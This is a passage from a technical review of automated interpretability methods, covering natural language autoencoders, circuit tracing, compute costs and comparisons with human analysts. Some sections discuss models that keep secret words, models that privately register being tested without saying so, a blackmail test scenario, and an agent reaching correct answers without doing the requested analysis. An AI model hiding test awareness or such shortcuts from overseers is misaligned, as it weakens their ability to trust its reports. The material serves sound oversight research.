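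Two studies give better evidence that the descriptions contain information the model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. It did better with NLA descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself for nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question. The information must have been in the activations, although the verbalizer may have drawn the final conclusion. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of its original version. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

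### Do the descriptions explain anything?

A true description of an activation may still fail to explain the model's later computation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, and treats the later computation as a separate matter. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction cannot show whether a description explains that computation. Their example is a description that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not worsen the reconstruction, and neither would replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second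 part does affect the reconstruction, it is rewarded for moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not it is true.

Šekrst and Geld contrast the reconstruction test with the swap of "Texas" for "California" features in the Dallas experiment, which would probably have failed if the two-step account had been wrong. The reconstruction test has no such step, because it doesn't examine what the model would do if its state were different. They also object to how Anthropic presented the method to the public. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding Claude's thoughts, which could lead a regulator to treat an NLA's output as testimony.

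The developers use other evidence besides reconstruction. In one experiment, they deleted single claims from descriptions. Removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that these results would be expected if reconstruction depended on how close a claim was to the subject, not on whether it was true. The experiment also didn't test any claims about the model's reasoning, because all the deleted claims were about the input text.

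Steering provides stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to end a couplet with "rabbit", and an NLA description included that word before the model began the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". In another case, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect.

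The second case is more convincing because the edit didn't name the numbers that the model then produced. But it mainly shows that the reconstructor can turn a sentence about penalties into a vector that affects the model accordingly. The vector might have worked even if the verbalizer's original description had been partly wrong, just as adding a sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer without revealing why it gave the earlier one.

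The developers' most systematic evidence is about whether a model internally represents that it might be in a test. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if the description for any of them mentioned a test. Two of 50 transcripts of people using Claude for programming were positive, and both were about designing evaluations. More than 5% of transcripts were positive on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's output never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts lowered the rate of positive transcripts or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested changed the rate in the expected direction.

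Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would pass the same checks without being a belief about being tested. This is a good objection to the comparisons between prompts but a weaker one to steering, where the prompt stays the same. In steering, however, the NLA's output may simply reflect the vector that the researchers added. The method can also miss suspicions of being tested that are explicit in the model's output. In a test where a model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, NLAs found suspicion in fewer transcripts than a reader of the output did, because few of the 50 tokens were near the relevant sentences.

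Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then checking them with other methods, as they did in their own audits. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's wrong result, the NLA's explanation was that the model had already worked out the answer, and an attribution graph supported this. Šekrst and Geld accept the advice but point out that it is hardest to follow in the most important cases, because nobody can independently observe a hidden aim or an unspoken suspicion in a deployed model.

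An explanation should also help people predict what the model would do in a different situation. Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and others tested this in 2026 by trying to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictions made using several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than those made from the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, no verbalizer could supply that information, and the only way to get it would be to change the prompt and run the model again.

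## Measurements of time, memory and money

Tracing a circuit used to be the slow part of an automated pipeline, but on short prompts it can now take seconds of GPU time. Naming the parts usually takes minutes, and thorough testing takes hours. Most of these measurements come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and prompts of a sentence or less. Tracing takes much more compute as prompts get longer.

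### Throughput is not waiting time

The most useful timing comes from ADAG. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts on Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours with four H100s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. That is about 86,400 GPU-seconds in total, or 8.6 GPU-seconds per prompt. This covers tracing but not grouping or naming.

A user might wait about 35 seconds for a graph, even though each GPU averaged one every 8.6 seconds, because each GPU worked on four prompts at once and every prompt may have to wait for the whole batch. A prompt with a GPU to itself would probably take between 8.6 seconds, if batching saved no time, and 35 seconds, if the GPU handled four prompts as quickly as one. Using four GPUs would not shorten the wait, since each traced different prompts. Together, they finished a graph every 2.2 seconds on average, which matters to someone searching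 thousands of stored conversations but not to someone waiting for a single explanation.

Arora and colleagues gained much of the speed by replacing a general-purpose library for reading activations with plain PyTorch code, removing unnecessary pauses and combining many gradient computations into batches. They benchmarked running time and peak GPU memory on the state-capital questions, but only for tracing and attribution profiles, so the benchmark leaves out ADAG's many calls to other language models. With 64 groups, separate descriptions of inputs and outputs, and five candidates for each, ADAG has to generate and score 640 descriptions. Using 20 candidates improved the scores substantially, but it requires 2,560 descriptions. ADAG can do this work in advance only if the operator already knows what kind of prompt to expect.

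The time needed to find a circuit also depends on what the circuit has to explain. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about three hours for a single circuit on an H200, a GPU with more memory than the H100. That is more than a thousand times as long as ADAG takes per prompt. However, this circuit had to explain a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, so the two tasks are not directly comparable.

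### When testing costs more than explaining

Probe prompting takes 14 to 24 minutes per circuit for Gemma 2 2B on one L4, a much slower data-centre GPU. Birardi and Paulo's figure covers the graph, the probe responses, the grouping and the final diagram. In their batch experiments, they kept 200 to 700 features per graph and used four or five probes, so they measured 800 to 3,500 responses per graph. Their pipeline requests the graph and the responses from Neuronpedia, so some of the time may be spent waiting for a remote server. Faster hardware and local computation would probably help, but the published version is too slow to use during a conversation.

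Testing the groups took far more computation than explaining the prompts. For the 50 US states, Birardi and Paulo ran their swap experiments for 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Explaining 50 prompts at 14 to 24 minutes each would take 12 to 20 hours on a single L4. The tests therefore used about 7 to 12 times as many GPU-hours, on much faster GPUs.

This unusually thorough test covered 2,450 ordered pairs of states, with seven combinations of groups for each pair, random controls and, where a swap failed, a search for a better steering strength. It averaged 200 GPU-seconds per pair. Sweeps over books, products and paintings, with 90 to 132 pairs each, took 0.6 to 1.6 hours on the same eight GPUs.

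Interventions also took most of the computing time in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which looks for the parts of an attribution graph that hold an edited fact. Measuring 154,345 patches for 24 edits took 10.3 hours on one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, or about a quarter of a second per patch and 25 minutes per edit. A live system could run a few interventions to check its main claim, but not a full sweep with controls.

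### Waiting for the labels

Patel and colleagues report prices and token counts for language-model annotation. With GPT-5 mini, annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and annotating one of about 585 features costs about $0.60, or roughly a tenth of a cent per feature. Both amounts are far less than the cost of paying a researcher for one or two hours.

The waiting times in the table are rough estimates based on the number of output tokens, at a rate of 100 tokens per second for each call. They exclude network delays and the time the model takes to process its input.

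| How the calls run | 40–80 features, 13,000 output tokens | About 585 features, 214,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 2 min 10 s | 36 min |
| Descriptions in parallel; grouping uses half the tokens | about 1 min | about 18 min |
| Descriptions in parallel; grouping uses a fifth of the tokens | about 30 s | about 7 min |

The two lower rows use assumed splits between describing and grouping, because the token counts combine the two. Descriptions are independent, so a program can request them all at once and wait only for the slowest. The grouping calls have to run in sequence, because each batch of 50 features builds on the groups from the previous batch. A graph with 585 features needs 13 grouping calls: one to create the groups, 11 to assign the remaining features and one to clean up.

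Parallel calls therefore make the small graph easily fast enough for a conversational turn, but the large one probably still takes too long. Running the calls in parallel doesn't change the price. Storing the descriptions for reuse would save both time and money, but the grouping has to be repeated for each prompt.

All of these figures are for one output token. Annotating a graph for every token of a 300-token reply would cost about $15 with the small graphs and $180 with the large ones.

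### Training and storing a transcoder

Methods based on transcoders need a trained transcoder before they can produce any explanations. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $400. Spread over 1,000 graphs, that adds about 40 cents to each, which is more than it costs to annotate a small graph.

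The cost is high for such a small model because each cross-layer feature needs one vector to read from the residual stream and another for every layer it writes to. With *N* features per layer, vectors of length *d* and *L* layers, the number of parameters, apart from small constants, is

*P* = *N* · *d* · [*L* + *L*(*L* + 1)/2]

Here *N* is 65,536, *d* is 2,048 and *L* is 16, so *P* is about 20 billion. The transcoder is about 16 times as large as the model it explains. Doubling the number of layers would almost quadruple the number of writing vectors. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) points out that even ordinary SAEs can have more parameters than the model.

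Single-layer transcoders need far fewer writing vectors and are cheaper to train. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a full set:

operations = 2*MD* + 6*PD*

*M* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the number of training tokens and *P* is now the number of parameters in the single-layer transcoders. The first term is the number of operations needed to run the model and collect activations, and the second is the number needed to train the transcoders on them. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, 380 million tokens and 32,000 features per layer, the total is 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed would need roughly 15 hours.

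That estimate is for a single successful run, and researchers usually need several attempts to find good settings. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a transcoder for one layer took about three H200-hours. Five sets covering all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 H200-hours, or 28 per set, but training runs and searches for good settings at one layer of the same model took about 300. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, notes that researchers typically train SAEs separately for each layer, and often for several places within a layer, so time, memory and storage all grow with the model.

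Training also requires a lot of disk space. Draye and colleagues recorded activations in advance because recomputing them each time was slower. The activations for 300 million tokens would have taken up about 20 terabytes. Storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the files reduced this to about 4 terabytes, but the rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 72 GPU-hours for training an activation verbalizer on Llama 3, compared with one GPU-hour for a logistic probe. However, the verbalizer can answer many questions, while each new property needs its own probe.

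### Labelling millions of features

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that describing a million features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $200. Checking the descriptions costs much more. The table converts their prices to the cost for a million features, with 100 passages per feature.

| Task | Cost per million features |
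|---|---|
| Write a description | $200 |
| Compare the description with passages using a small embedding model | $500 |
| Predict which passages activate the feature | $5,880 |
| Judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature | $6,760 |
| Predict the activation at every token | $36,000–187,000 |

The last three rows use Llama 70B as the judge. The two cheaper of these cost about nine times as much with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same prices, describing the 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $6,000, and checking which passages activate each feature would cost about $176,000. An operator is therefore likely to check only a sample, which would leave most of the labels in a live explanation unchecked.

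Prices also vary a lot between projects. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of about $5 for describing 540 features and $45 for scoring them. Per description, this is nearly 50 times Paulo and colleagues' figure, although the pipeline came from the same line of work. Differences in the language model and the number of examples may explain some of the gap. Both sets of prices are more than a year old, so their ratios are probably more informative than the dollar amounts.

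To describe a feature, the software first needs text on which the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features per layer were never active in that sample, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. A larger or more suitable sample would provide examples for some of the inactive features, but would cost more. These gaps matter for monitoring because an unusual request might activate features that had no examples. Describing features only when they first appear in a graph, and then storing the descriptions, saves money but makes the first user wait.

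### When the model changes

The amount of this preparation that a new version of the model requires depends on the size of the change. *Circuit-Diff* adjusted an existing cross-layer transcoder after editing one fact in the model, and stopped after 100 training steps and about 181,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of the tokens Draye and colleagues used to train theirs from scratch. But changing one fact is a very small update, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has gone through weeks of further training.

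For larger changes, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* trains a transcoder on the difference between two versions of a model. The full method needs an estimated 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for 8,000 features per layer, about five times as many as a new set of ordinary transcoders of the same size. Adapters can show what changed, but they don't reduce the computation needed to keep a live system up to date.

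Tracing neurons avoids the retraining, but a developer that updates its model every month would still have to check the stored neuron descriptions each time.

### Longer prompts

ADAG would need more than its 8.6 GPU-seconds to analyze a long conversation. According to *circuit-tracer*'s developers, the number of active transcoder features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. *circuit-tracer* runs one backward pass for each feature, and each pass covers more tokens when the prompt is longer. The computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much.

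The memory for the graph grows in the same way, because any feature might connect to any other. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 10-token prompt would have 2,350 features and a table of 5.5 million possible connections. A 1,000-token prompt would have 235,000 features and 55 billion possible connections. At four bytes per connection, that table would take up about 220 GB, more than any GPU in these studies can hold.

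Programs therefore limit the number of features. The package page for a version of *circuit-tracer* lists a default maximum of 7,500. At 235 features per token, a prompt would reach this limit after 32 tokens, and any features left out could still have mattered.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into these limits in *CodeCircuit* when they used attribution graphs to judge whether lines of generated code were correct. They worked with Gemma 2 2B on a single GPU, kept at most 8,192 features and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, a length that a short function with its instructions can easily exceed. They acknowledge that the overhead may rule out real-time use on long programs, and suggest tracing only important decision points.

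ADAG scales better in that the number of neurons it keeps need not grow with the prompt, because its threshold for keeping a neuron is a fixed share of the output score. It still has to run its backward passes over the whole text.

### Larger models, gradient memory and serving software

Researchers have tested *circuit-tracer* on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The package page also lists transcoders for models with up to 27 billion, but these need an experimental version of the software that is slower and uses more memory. The program is designed for models that fit on one GPU. Since the transcoders are often much larger than the model, the program keeps their writing vectors on disk and loads them when needed. Loading them takes some time, but it allows the program to trace Gemma 2 2B on a GPU with 15 GB of memory. *Circuit-Diff* used a similar arrangement for a transcoder with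 426,000 features, and its GPU's 48 GB of memory was still the main constraint. ADAG can split a model across several GPUs, which allowed Arora and colleagues to trace Qwen3 32B.

Computing gradients takes more memory than generating text. During generation, the software can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, keeping only the keys and values that attention will need for later tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, these take up about 0.13 MB per token at 16 bits per number. A backward pass uses many of the activations that would otherwise be discarded. Each of the model's 32 MLP blocks has 14,336 neurons, and storing two numbers per neuron takes about 1.8 MB per token, 14 times as much as the keys and values. For a conversation of 10,000 tokens, that comes to 18 GB, more than the model's own weights. Software can recompute these activations instead of storing them,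 but the user then waits longer.

The software that companies use to serve models makes live tracing harder. Programs such as vLLM are fast because they process many users' requests together and run only forward passes. Arora and colleagues used vLLM for some of the language models that generate and score descriptions, but traced the circuits in ordinary PyTorch, which supports gradients. A live service would probably need a second copy of the model for tracing. This copy could process the finished reply in a single forward pass and then compute the gradients, without generating the reply again. But the operator would have to pay for more GPUs or accept slower replies while the existing ones ran the traces.

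Probes, SAE features and lenses avoid most of these problems because they need no backward pass once they are ready. The serving software only has to make the activations available.

The table places the methods on the three time scales. The running times are for the models and short prompts used in the studies, and the waiting times for written output again assume 100 tokens per second.

| Method | Within one token | Within one turn | In advance |
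|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Score the token | – | Collect labelled examples; about 1 GPU-hour of training |
| SAE features | Find active features and look up their labels | – | Train the SAE and describe its features |
| Jacobian lens | Check for a small set of words | Read the full vocabulary at selected layers | Average the gradients over 1,000 prompts |
| Natural language autoencoder | – | Describe one activation in about 5 seconds | Train both copies of the model |
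| ADAG | – | Trace a short prompt in about 9–35 seconds | Group and label neurons on related prompts |
| Language-model annotation | – | Group 40–80 features in about 1 minute; about 585 take too long | Train transcoders; describe features |
| Probe prompting | – | Too slow at 14–24 minutes | Train the cross-layer transcoder |
| ACDC | – | Too slow at 99 minutes for GPT-2 | Search for circuits in known behaviours |
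| Intervention tests | – | Try a few patches or swaps | Run full sweeps with controls, up to 136 GPU-hours |

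## Comparisons with analysis done by hand

A fast explanation is useful only if it is about as good as the one a trained analyst would reach in an hour or two. Several studies have compared the two directly, and the automatic explanations usually scored about as well as the human ones, sometimes better. But the samples are small, language models did most of the scoring, and some of the human analyses are doubtful.

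### ACDC and the published circuits

In an early comparison in 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC could find circuits that people had already found by hand. For each published circuit, they counted, at a range of thresholds, how many of its connections ACDC kept and how many others it included. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", ACDC recovered all five component types that the manual analysis of GPT-2 Small had described.

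ACDC did less well on indirect object identification. The manual analysis had found "negative" attention heads, which lower the score of the correct name. ACDC missed them when it measured logit difference, because removing a head that hurts the answer improves that measure. With KL divergence it found them, but only at very low thresholds that also kept many other connections.

The best measure also varied by task. A task-specific measure worked well for a circuit that completes Python documentation, while the logit difference worsened the results for indirect object identification. Conmy and colleagues could see this only because they already had circuits to compare with.

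ACDC's developers warned that the published circuits were not a fully reliable standard. The circuit for indirect object identification has 1,041 connections, and such circuits probably include some connections that don't matter and omit others that do. Where ACDC and a published circuit disagree, either could be wrong.

### Comparing groups of features

Newer pipelines also group and name features, so a comparison needs some way to score a group. Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated as demonstrations for *circuit-tracer*. A language model wrote a description of every group, human or automatic, based on the descriptions of its member features. A judge, GPT-5 mini, then took two tests:

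- **Feature detection:** from ten feature descriptions, pick the one that belongs to the group. Guessing gives 10%.
- **Text detection:** from ten passages, pick the five that activate features in the group. Guessing gives 50%.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 4.0 |
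| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison with the human groups because the group sizes are similar. GPT-5 mini had also formed the automatic groups, which might have biased its scores in their favour, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave lower scores. On feature detection, it gave the human groups 58.3% and the full automatic groups 84.9%, but on text detection the human groups scored slightly higher, at 72.0% to 70.9%.

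The large gap on feature detection is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pipeline groups features with similar descriptions and the test then checks whether the features in a group have similar descriptions. Human annotators can also consider how features connect and what they do in the particular prompt, so they may have good reasons to group features whose descriptions differ.

The wrong options in the test came from features that the annotator had left ungrouped, which may also have put the human groups at a disadvantage. Someone who groups 34 features in a graph of nearly 600 probably leaves out many that would have fitted, and the judge gets no credit for picking one of those. The smaller automatic groups have the same problem, which might explain part of the rise to 93.4% when the pipeline sorted every feature. The human and automatic groups were practically equal on text detection,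 which depends less on the wording of descriptions.

Neither test used the names that the annotators had given their groups, so the comparison covers only the grouping. The 15 graphs also cover only seven kinds of prompt. Three prompts ask about Michael Jordan's sport, in English, French and Spanish. Three are analogies about countries, three test subject–verb agreement, two ask which season follows spring, and two are single-digit sums. Of the remaining two, one involves an acronym and the other is a sentence about a guitarist.

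The pipeline's annotated graphs often look like those made by hand. For example, both versions of the Michael Jordan graph have a basketball group. But on one of the season prompts, the pipeline had a "say summer" group where the human annotator used a more general group for seasons and times of year.

### Expected steps and missing mechanisms

In a larger test, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Their pipeline produced a group for the right state or country on 97 of them. A manual check of the other three found that the pipeline had overlooked the relevant features in two graphs and that the third had none left after pruning. The pipeline rarely misses a step that people already expect. A test of whether it can find unexpected steps would be harder to pass and more useful for oversight.

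Lindsey and colleagues found by hand that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts to see whether its labels would reveal anything similar. A language model sorted the 1,885 group names and classified only 12 as naming an arithmetic mechanism. About two thirds named tokens in the prompt, such as the plus sign, and most of the others referred to number outputs in general.

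Part of the difference may come from the models, since the manual analysis was of Claude and the pipeline ran on Gemma. In the two examples that Patel and colleagues show, the graph explains only the first digit of the sum. These uninformative groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs. The tests therefore measure whether the members of a group belong together, and a group can pass both without explaining anything about how the model adds.

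### Comparing descriptions

Arora and colleagues compared human and automatic descriptions of the eight groups of Llama neurons that researchers had earlier put together by hand for the Dallas prompt. They gave one expert annotator the same examples as the models that write ADAG's descriptions. ADAG's simulator then scored both sets of descriptions, and the table gives the correlations.

| Group | Inputs: model | Inputs: human | Outputs: model | Outputs: human |
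|---|---|---|---|---|
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| **Mean** | **0.774** | **0.779** | **0.812** | **0.648** |

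In describing inputs, the annotator and the model each scored higher on four groups. In describing outputs, the model scored higher on seven and tied on "say Austin". But the model's score is for the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same simulator scores used in the comparison. If the model's descriptions of outputs averaged 0.65, about the same as the annotator's, and their scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08, the best of 20 would average about 0.80, close to the model's 0.812.

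ADAG also picks the best of several candidates in normal use, so this is a reasonable test of the pipeline, but it doesn't show that a typical description from the model is better than the expert's. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored the output descriptions, so the scores may favour wording that suits that model.

People seem to find it hard to judge how a feature changes a model's text. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, both for what activates each feature and how it changes the model's text. The study suggests that the second task is hard because people have to notice subtle changes across several texts. In a separate test of annotators, a language model did better than the people.

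### The Dallas graph with 21 features or 458

Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic grouping of the Dallas graph with the human-annotated version on Neuronpedia, the only human version available for their prompts. Besides completeness, they measured replacement, the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes through grouped features.

| | Human | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|
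| Features | 21 | 458 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The automatic version covers more but needs about 22 times as many features, and the human annotator's features account for far more influence per feature. In a test of changing the model's answer to "Austin" on prompts for 49 other states, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. The human groups amplified only 4 features per attempt on average, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups.

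The automatic diagram is still easy to read because it has only eight groups, but it is harder to verify, since a reader would have to check whether 458 features fit their labels. The larger version might still be better for someone who worries about missing a minor influence.

### Agents that repeat published analyses

Some researchers use agents, language models that plan and run their own experiments, to explain what each component of a known circuit does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a list of the components in each of six circuits from earlier papers, 20 prompts per task and standard tools such as activation patching. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, tested them and revised them, using about 14 tool calls. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the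 published ones.

The agent matched many of the published explanations, but usually not all of them. A simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single step.

Claude may have memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for indirect object identification, it listed the attention heads by number and described their roles, without running any experiments. It had not mentioned this while analysing the circuit, and most of its explanations had avoided the published terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. On another task, Claude could guess a mechanism close to the published one from the task alone.

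To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially only when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Memory therefore can't explain all of Claude's success, since shuffling the results wouldn't have affected it. But Claude did almost as well when half the mixture was shuffled as it did with only real results. It may have relied on memory in that case, or the real pattern may still have been visible.

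Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, chose a circuit that their models were less likely to have seen, because the paper describing it came out after the models' reported training cutoffs. The circuit has ten components and adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Khan and colleagues used their own interventions to work out each component's role, and three people then rated the agents' explanations. The table gives the majority verdicts.

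| Model running the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for one that caused it. It had been the best of these models at explaining small artificial circuits, but that success didn't carry over. Claude's result is the most encouraging in this group of studies because memory is unlikely to explain it, although it comes from a single circuit.

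An agent can also reach the right conclusion without doing the analysis. Khan and colleagues gave 31 small circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the circuit's overall task as often as their own agent did, in about 77% of cases. But it ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct answer reached this way gets full credit when only final answers are compared, even though such an agent would be useless on a model whose internal computation doesn't match its apparent behaviour.

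### How well human analysts agree

No pipeline can agree with two experts who read the same graph differently. Patel and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Birardi and Paulo each had only one human version of any graph or description, so their results can't show how much a second expert's version would have differed.

Studies of smaller judgements give some idea. They usually report Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed agreement *p* for the agreement *c* expected by chance:

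κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated interpretations of 40 SAE features. They largely agreed on how plausible the interpretations were, with a κ of 0.84 on a five-point scale, using a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. When they had to label each feature "equivalent", "shift" or "break", they gave the same label to 70% of the features. They would have agreed on about 29% by chance, so κ was only (0.70 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.58.

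Khan and colleagues found closer agreement between two people who scored 68 explanations of components from small circuits and had the correct answers to compare with, with a κ of 0.83 for the components and 0.96 for the overall task. In all of these cases, people rated finished explanations. Analysts who start from a raw graph probably agree less, because they also have to decide which features matter, how to group them and what to call them.

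Language models can replace human judges fairly well on such ratings. In the same test, κ between the model judges and the people was 0.76 for components and 0.80 for tasks. *C²R* (2026), a study of SAE training, had three people predict when 30 features would be active, and GPT-5 mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. But people's and the model's scores for the features had a correlation of only 0.74. A match rate can be high because one answer is much more common than the other, so the correlation is more relevant for judging which features have good descriptions.

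### Errors and gaps in the human analyses

Some disagreements involved doubtful human labels. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may still behave as described on the original task, but the label is too simple as a general account. Scoring against it would penalise an agent for noticing the problem.

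Haklay and colleagues also tried a standard that doesn't depend on human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between the heads, and these distances can be used to compute a silhouette score for any grouping.

| Task | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Random groups |
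|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The experts' published groups beat the agent's average on all five tasks, so they hold up on a test they weren't designed for. The agent's best run beat them on three tasks, but it had the advantage of being picked from 15 groupings. Even the experts' groups never scored above 0.21 out of 1. Either these groups overlap a good deal, or swapping weights is a poor way to measure what heads have in common.

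Human labels can also be accurate but too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled for work by Marks and colleagues, and found only 235 different labels. The experts had used "plural nouns" for 101 features, spread over many layers of two models. On average, someone who knows only a feature's label is left with as much uncertainty as if they were choosing among about seven equally likely features. If a pipeline also labelled one of the 101 features "plural nouns", it would agree perfectly with the expert, but a reader still wouldn't know what distinguishes that feature from the other 100.

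The overlap is probably greater than in a random sample, because Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement, where many features concern singular and plural. The annotators also knew more than they put in their labels. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". In some notes, they wrote that a "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra or in scientific writing, the kind of detail a reader would need to tell these features apart.

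## Tests by intervention and on circuits known in advance

An automatic explanation can match an expert's and still be wrong about the model. To test an explanation by intervention, researchers change the model's internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Automatically labelled groups have done well on such tests for short factual prompts, although the highest published success rate comes from keeping the best of many attempts. Tests of whole circuits are harder to interpret because their scores depend on how researchers switch off the rest of the model, and because circuits with very little in common can get similar scores.

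### What a correct label predicts

If a group of features represents Texas, suppressing it should make the model less likely to answer "Austin", and switching it on in a prompt about another state should make "Austin" more likely. Changing random features should have neither effect. For a fair comparison, the random set needs the same number of features in the same layers, because a larger change disturbs the model more, whatever the features represent.

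The second prediction is much more demanding than the first. Almost any large disturbance can remove a correct answer, but to produce one particular new answer, the features have to make it more likely than every alternative. In Birardi and Paulo's tests on US capitals, matched random features removed the original answer 83% of the time, compared with 93% for the labelled groups. In their three other domains, the random features removed it more often than the labelled ones did.

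### Entity swaps

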